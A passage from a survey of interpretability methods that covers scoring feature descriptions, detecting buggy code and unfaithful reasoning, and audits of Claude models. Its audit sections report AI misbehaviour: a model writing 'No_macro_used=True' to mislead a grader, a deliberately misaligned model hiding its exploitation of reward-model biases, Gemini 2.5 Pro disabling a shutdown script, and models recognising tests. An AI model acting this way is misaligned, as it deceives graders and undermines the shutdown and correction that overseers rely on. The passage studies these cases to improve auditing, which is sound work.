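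About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B promoted a coherent group of tokens, though the exact share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers were readable mainly from the input side and features in late layers mainly from the output side. Liu and Deng also tested their readings on Gemma 2 9B and Llama by switching off features that had a clear output meaning. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the test, this changed the logit of the predicted token more than switching off a comparable feature without a clear output meaning.

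A feature that doesn't promote a clear set of words may still matter. It might change which earlier tokens its position attends to, or make later positions more likely to attend to that one. A short phrase about its inputs or a list of the words it promotes would leave out these effects.

### Agents that revise their descriptions

One way to improve a description is to look for cases that would prove it wrong. If a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten", both "cats" and "pets" fit the evidence, and a prompt about dogs would help decide between them. DAFI has a language model write prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not. It then measures the activations and takes the harmonic mean of the two success rates. If 90% of the prompts that should activate the feature do so, but only 60% of the others leave it inactive, the score is 0.72.

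For outputs, DAFI changes the feature's activation and checks which tokens become more or less likely. A judge then assesses whether the described link between input and output fits the evidence. If any part fails, the agent revises that part and tests again, for up to ten rounds. On 100 features, its input descriptions scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an agent that describes only inputs. Its output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method without repeated revision.

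These scores probably overstate DAFI's performance a little, because it keeps revising until its own tests pass. A different language model agreed with 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions on outputs and 80.4% of those on the link between inputs and outputs. The agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature, or about 32 million for a small graph of 42 features, so this kind of testing should be done in advance.

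Another way to gather evidence is to put every token in the vocabulary into a very short text, such as "The" followed by the token, and record the feature's response. For a single feature, this meant processing 87% fewer token positions than scanning the text collection. The resulting input descriptions scored 88.5% after revision, compared with the 91.4% that DAFI reached with stored examples. Short texts can miss features that need more context, although DAFI can adapt the template.

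### Missed activations

A description may fit every passage that activates a feature and still be too broad. For example, a feature labelled "harmful requests" might activate only on harmful requests but stay inactive on many of them. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature, such as "algebra", activates in place of a general one, such as "mathematics".

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without using descriptions. They showed 15 passages that activate a feature to GPT-4.1 mini, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

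The missed activations seem to result from the features rather than the new texts. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The rate of missed activations in the whole dictionary is unknown because the researchers had to exclude 79% of the features, mostly rare ones or ones that needed longer context.

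The failure affects only about 6% of high-scoring features, but it matters for monitoring. If a "harmful requests" feature is missing from a live graph, the user can't conclude that the request was harmless. Larger dictionaries don't solve the problem, because average sensitivity fell as the dictionaries grew.

### Error bounds

Researchers can also calculate how far a score might be from its true value. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give bounds for several measures. If an algorithm chooses from a list of *C* concepts after testing them on *n* random examples, then with probability 1 − δ every measured accuracy is within this distance of the true one:

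√(ln(2*C*/δ) / 2*n*)

With 1,000 candidate concepts, 100 examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 0.23. With 10,000 examples, it shrinks to 0.023. The margin is still 0.14 for a single description chosen beforehand and tested on 100 examples. These are worst-case bounds, so the typical error is smaller, but they suggest caution about differences of a few hundredths between individual features.

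Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one passage in a thousand, a description that never applies is 99.9% accurate. Recall, the share of passages containing the concept on which the feature is active, is more informative. But only about ten of 10,000 random passages would contain the concept, so the margin of error for recall would be 0.43.

Yan and colleagues also resample the data many times and choose a concept each time. In their experiments, they used 100 resamples and collected the most frequent answers until these covered at least 95 of the runs. This gives a set of possible concepts instead of a single label. They tested the method on image models with fixed lists of concepts, and their guarantee holds only if the right concept is on the list and fits the neuron better than all the others by a clear margin. A language model writing free text has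 no such list, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly, but an operator could still draw new examples and see whether the description changes.

### Reporting a score

Chen proposes a condition for treating a score as evidence about a description. Let *S* be the best score that any rule from a chosen set can get on the same items without using the description. The real description should score above *S*, and a shuffled one should not.

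The stored GPT-2 fuzzing tests fail the first part, since 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev's simulations on web text pass if the set contains only rules based on token position. The best fixed position scored 0.015, compared with 0.013 for shuffled descriptions and 0.331 for real ones. Meeting the condition rules out only the giveaways covered by the set, and someone may later find one that it omits.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several random draws and reporting how well the scores agree. They suggest an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the top features of at least twice the chance level. Both are minimum requirements, since a test can give the same wrong answer every time.

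Repeated draws and shuffled descriptions multiply the compute needed for scoring, which is already many times the compute needed to write the descriptions. Developers could run these controls in advance for the features that appear most often in graphs. A live display could then mark the remaining descriptions as unchecked.

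## Results on practical tasks and in model audits

Automatic explanations have led researchers to real faults, including bad training data for Claude Opus 4.6. It is harder to show that they reveal things simpler methods would have missed. Several studies compared them only with weak alternatives, and their advantage over stronger ones was sometimes small or nonexistent.

### Predicting which lines of code are wrong

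CodeCircuit, a method by He and colleagues, judges generated code without running it. It reduces the attribution graph for each line to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how much influence passes through error terms and how much the graph depends on a few central nodes. He and colleagues then train a classifier to identify mistakes from these numbers. The method adapts CRV, an earlier technique for checking written reasoning.

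The programs were Gemma 2 2B's solutions to short programming problems. The table gives the AUC for telling wrong lines from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Language | Best comparison method | CodeCircuit | CodeCircuit trained on another language (better of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Java | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| C++ | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

An AUC of 0.80 is still too low for a useful code checker. At a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong Python lines, CodeCircuit also flags 78% of the correct ones. In 100 lines with about 18 wrong, it would catch about 17 of the wrong lines and raise 64 false alarms. The last column suggests that most of what the classifier learns is specific to one language.

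The comparison methods were weak. They measured how confident Gemma was in its output or how its activations changed along the way, and most did little better than chance. He and colleagues didn't test a probe on the same activations or a language model that reads the code. GPT-4o would have scored perfectly as a judge because it supplied the labels. A fair test of a language model judge would need labels from another source.

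The labels may also have made the task easier. Once a line broke the requirements, GPT-4o had to mark every later line as wrong, so the lines labelled wrong are concentrated towards the end of a program. One of the classifier's inputs is the number of active features, which rises with the length of the text and differed by about half a standard deviation between correct and incorrect lines. CodeCircuit may therefore partly be detecting how far down the program a line is. Testing a classifier given only the line number would show how much this matters.

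He and colleagues report that the AUC rose to about 0.92 on 30-line programs. But CodeCircuit's 550-character limit leaves at most 18 characters per line, so these can't have been typical programs.

They also repaired one bug by intervention. In a binary search, Gemma had written `high = mid`, which can cause an infinite loop. Suppressing one feature, which they interpreted as a tendency towards greedy matching, made the model write `high = mid - 1` instead. The repair illustrates what a graph might offer a programmer beyond an error score, but a single case doesn't show how often this works.

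### Comparing circuits with written reasoning

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use circuits to find written reasoning that doesn't match how the model reached its answer. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, represents each sentence of the reasoning in two ways:

1. It selects a few tokens about which the model was uncertain, and where a different token would have changed the sentence or the model's next predictions.
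2. It traces a small attribution graph through these tokens and compresses the graph into a vector. This is the internal version of the sentence.
3. It averages the model's activations at layer 15 over all the sentence's tokens. This is the external version.

CIE-Scorer then links the sentences within each version, by order and by similarity, and measures how badly the two sets fit together:

distance = min over π of Σ [α(*A*₁(*i*,*j*) − *A*₂(*k*,*l*))² + (1 − α)‖*x*₁(*i*) − *x*₂(*k*)‖²] · π(*i*,*k*) · π(*j*,*l*)

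Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the sentence vectors of the two versions, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the strengths of the links, and π is how strongly each sentence in one version is matched to each sentence in the other. The distance grows if matched sentences differ or if the sentences depend on each other in different ways, and α sets the balance between these two differences. Training makes the distance small for reasoning labelled faithful and large for reasoning labelled unfaithful.

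The reasoning came from Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of examples that each method classified correctly.

| Questions | Best method without circuits | CRV, full circuits | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.5% | out of memory | 69.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 67.8% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Algebra | 73.7% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| Biomedicine | 70.2% | out of memory | 78.0% |

Among the methods without circuits, a language model that judged the reasoning against a detailed rubric did best on algebra and biomedicine. On the other two, the best method was a test of whether inserting mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrasing it changed the answer.

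CIE-Scorer's lead is moderate, and the test sets seem to be small. The published algebra percentages are consistent with a set of about 76 examples, where a 3.3-point lead is two or three examples. A second table in the paper swaps the accuracies for algebra and biomedicine.

The labels are a more basic problem. Human annotators judged reasoning unfaithful from signs they could observe, such as a justification that seemed to start from the answer, so CIE-Scorer learns to match the judgments of careful readers. Annotators would have labeled reasoning faithful if it looked sound to all of them but didn't match the model's computation. Evidence from inside the model would be most valuable in those cases, and this test can't show whether CIE-Scorer finds them.

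It is also unclear how much the circuits contribute. The external version already consists of the model's activations, and Shen and colleagues didn't compare CIE-Scorer with a simple probe trained on those activations. The detector didn't transfer well to or from algebra. For most pairs of datasets that included algebra, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was less than half the score it achieved when trained on the target dataset.

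The study does show that tracing can be selective. CRV traced every token, so it needed more than the 80 GB of memory on a data-centre GPU for two of the four datasets. CIE-Scorer traced 62–69% fewer tokens and needed about half the memory. Where both methods ran, CIE-Scorer took 68% less time on common misconceptions and 47% less on algebra. This is probably the most useful result for a live system, since written reasoning is usually far longer than the prompts in other tracing studies.

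### Answering questions from a graph

CodeCircuit and CIE-Scorer each score one property, but *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, uses a team of language-model agents to give written answers to questions, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents follow connections through an attribution graph over several steps. They need no extra training because each new task comes with written instructions and tools, such as one for steering transcoder features.

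Tan and colleagues tested whether the system could detect when a probe relied on spurious features, recover a secret word from models trained to conceal it, and find interventions that made a model bypass its safety training. On all three tasks, it did as well as or better than task-specific methods that did not use the graph.

One general system that equals three specialised ones would save researchers work, but an equal result doesn't show that the graph provided any extra information. Even a better result could come from the agents' own reasoning and knowledge. The cleanest test would compare the same agents with and without access to the graph.

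### Searching a thousand graphs

Patel and colleagues tried an open-ended search to see whether automatic annotation could find behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. They collected 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, leaving out those where the next word was obvious or uninformative, and annotated a graph of Gemma 2 2B's prediction for each. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting or surprising each graph was. The researchers reviewed ten of the graphs by hand and judged two to be interesting.

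One passage ended "the highway begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers and streams, although the passage hadn't mentioned water. The model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", which Patel and colleagues take as a sign of planning. The other passage was about a film that had won an Academy Award in one of the "Best" categories, and the graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other categories.

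Neither discovery needed a graph. A few sampled continuations would have shown the river, and a list of the most likely next words would have shown the award categories. The river groups are also weak evidence of planning, because "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river and could activate river features by association. A better test would be to suppress the river groups and check whether the continuation changes.

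Annotating all 1,000 graphs cost only around $50. Since the researchers looked only at the ten graphs that GPT-5.4 selected, the two successes are little evidence of how many interesting graphs it rejected. Reviewing a random sample of the other 990 would give an estimate of that number.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers saw the model behave strangely and wanted to know why. They used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe single activations in words, to find possible explanations to check.

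The most convincing case involved early versions of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a conversation in which the model had switched to Russian. Its descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the most plausible cue, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations that each switched to a different language, the descriptions named that language well before the switch and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

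The model seemed to be treating its users as foreigners writing in English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong support because it doesn't depend on the NLA, although only retraining without the examples would prove that they caused the behaviour. A simple search for English prompts with answers in other languages might also have found them, but the descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look.

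In another case, the model solved an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph showed features for numbers ending in 91 on the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's. This evidence supports the view that the answer came from the earlier result, but it doesn't establish whether the word "deception" in the descriptions was meaningful.

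Motives were also hard to confirm in an audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line of code, `No_macro_used=True`. According to the NLA descriptions, it was trying to mislead a grader. A person reading the code could have spotted the false statement, so the NLA added only a possible motive. The researchers studied this kind of motive further with the prompt that rewarded even numbers, but they used a different model, Opus 4.6. Its behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

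NLAs also provided evidence about whether the model recognised tests. Anthropic reports that descriptions mentioned a test in 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive coding, although the model's output never did. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary conversations. A transcript counted if the description of any of its 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test, so sampling more tokens would raise all these percentages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare evaluations.

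They acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test might also work. But the model could then piece together clues it had not connected earlier, or it could lie. A probe for signs of a test would avoid both problems and cost far less.

### A model with a hidden motive

In audits of real models, nobody knows for certain what there is to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it further to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided recommending doctors.

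An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just list the model's odd habits. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them.

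Whether the NLA still helped when agents could search the training data depended on which data they had:

- With all the training data, the NLA improved the success rate. The agents tended to search the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to be, and overlooked the invented documents.
- With only the data from the first stage, the NLA gave no benefit. The agents searched for terms such as "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

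A developer can usually search its own training data, so the comparison without that data is more relevant to an outside auditor, or to a motive that no particular document explains. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found in any of these conditions.

At a success rate of 13%, an auditor would need about five independent attempts for an even chance of at least one correct report, and would then have to work out which one was correct. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network, the depth used for Opus 4.6, mentioned some of the biases but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

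Trying several layers would require a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning phase alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, for a single layer. Reading every token is also impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Results like these have changed what two of the largest interpretability teams work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first and measures progress on concrete tasks.

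Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple form of steering, despite years of work on them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the same case to argue for judging methods by what they achieve on such tasks.

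Google DeepMind had a similar experience with SAEs. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends collecting examples and using a simpler method.

Sometimes no interpretability method was necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

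This worked because the written reasoning was informative, and that may not last. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason for a similar change at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, including break-ins to real computer systems. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

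Both teams have therefore stopped aiming for complete explanations, but Lindsey's argument makes the need for methods that read activations more urgent, while Google DeepMind's shutdown example supports trying to do without them. The two positions are compatible as long as researchers check whether each new model's written reasoning still reveals enough.

Some researchers object to the change itself. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Nanda and colleagues accept that part of the field should continue with basic science and that more ambitious goals might succeed with time. But they think too many researchers already prefer such work, partly because it is more satisfying.

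*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that interpretability methods add overhead but have to compete with methods that never look inside the model. It argues that the research that survives is therefore whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay says NLAs fail on both standards, because nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation and the description may be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both limitations. But in the Opus 4.6 audit, the descriptions prompted a search that found real mismatched training examples, which the researchers could confirm without trusting the descriptions.
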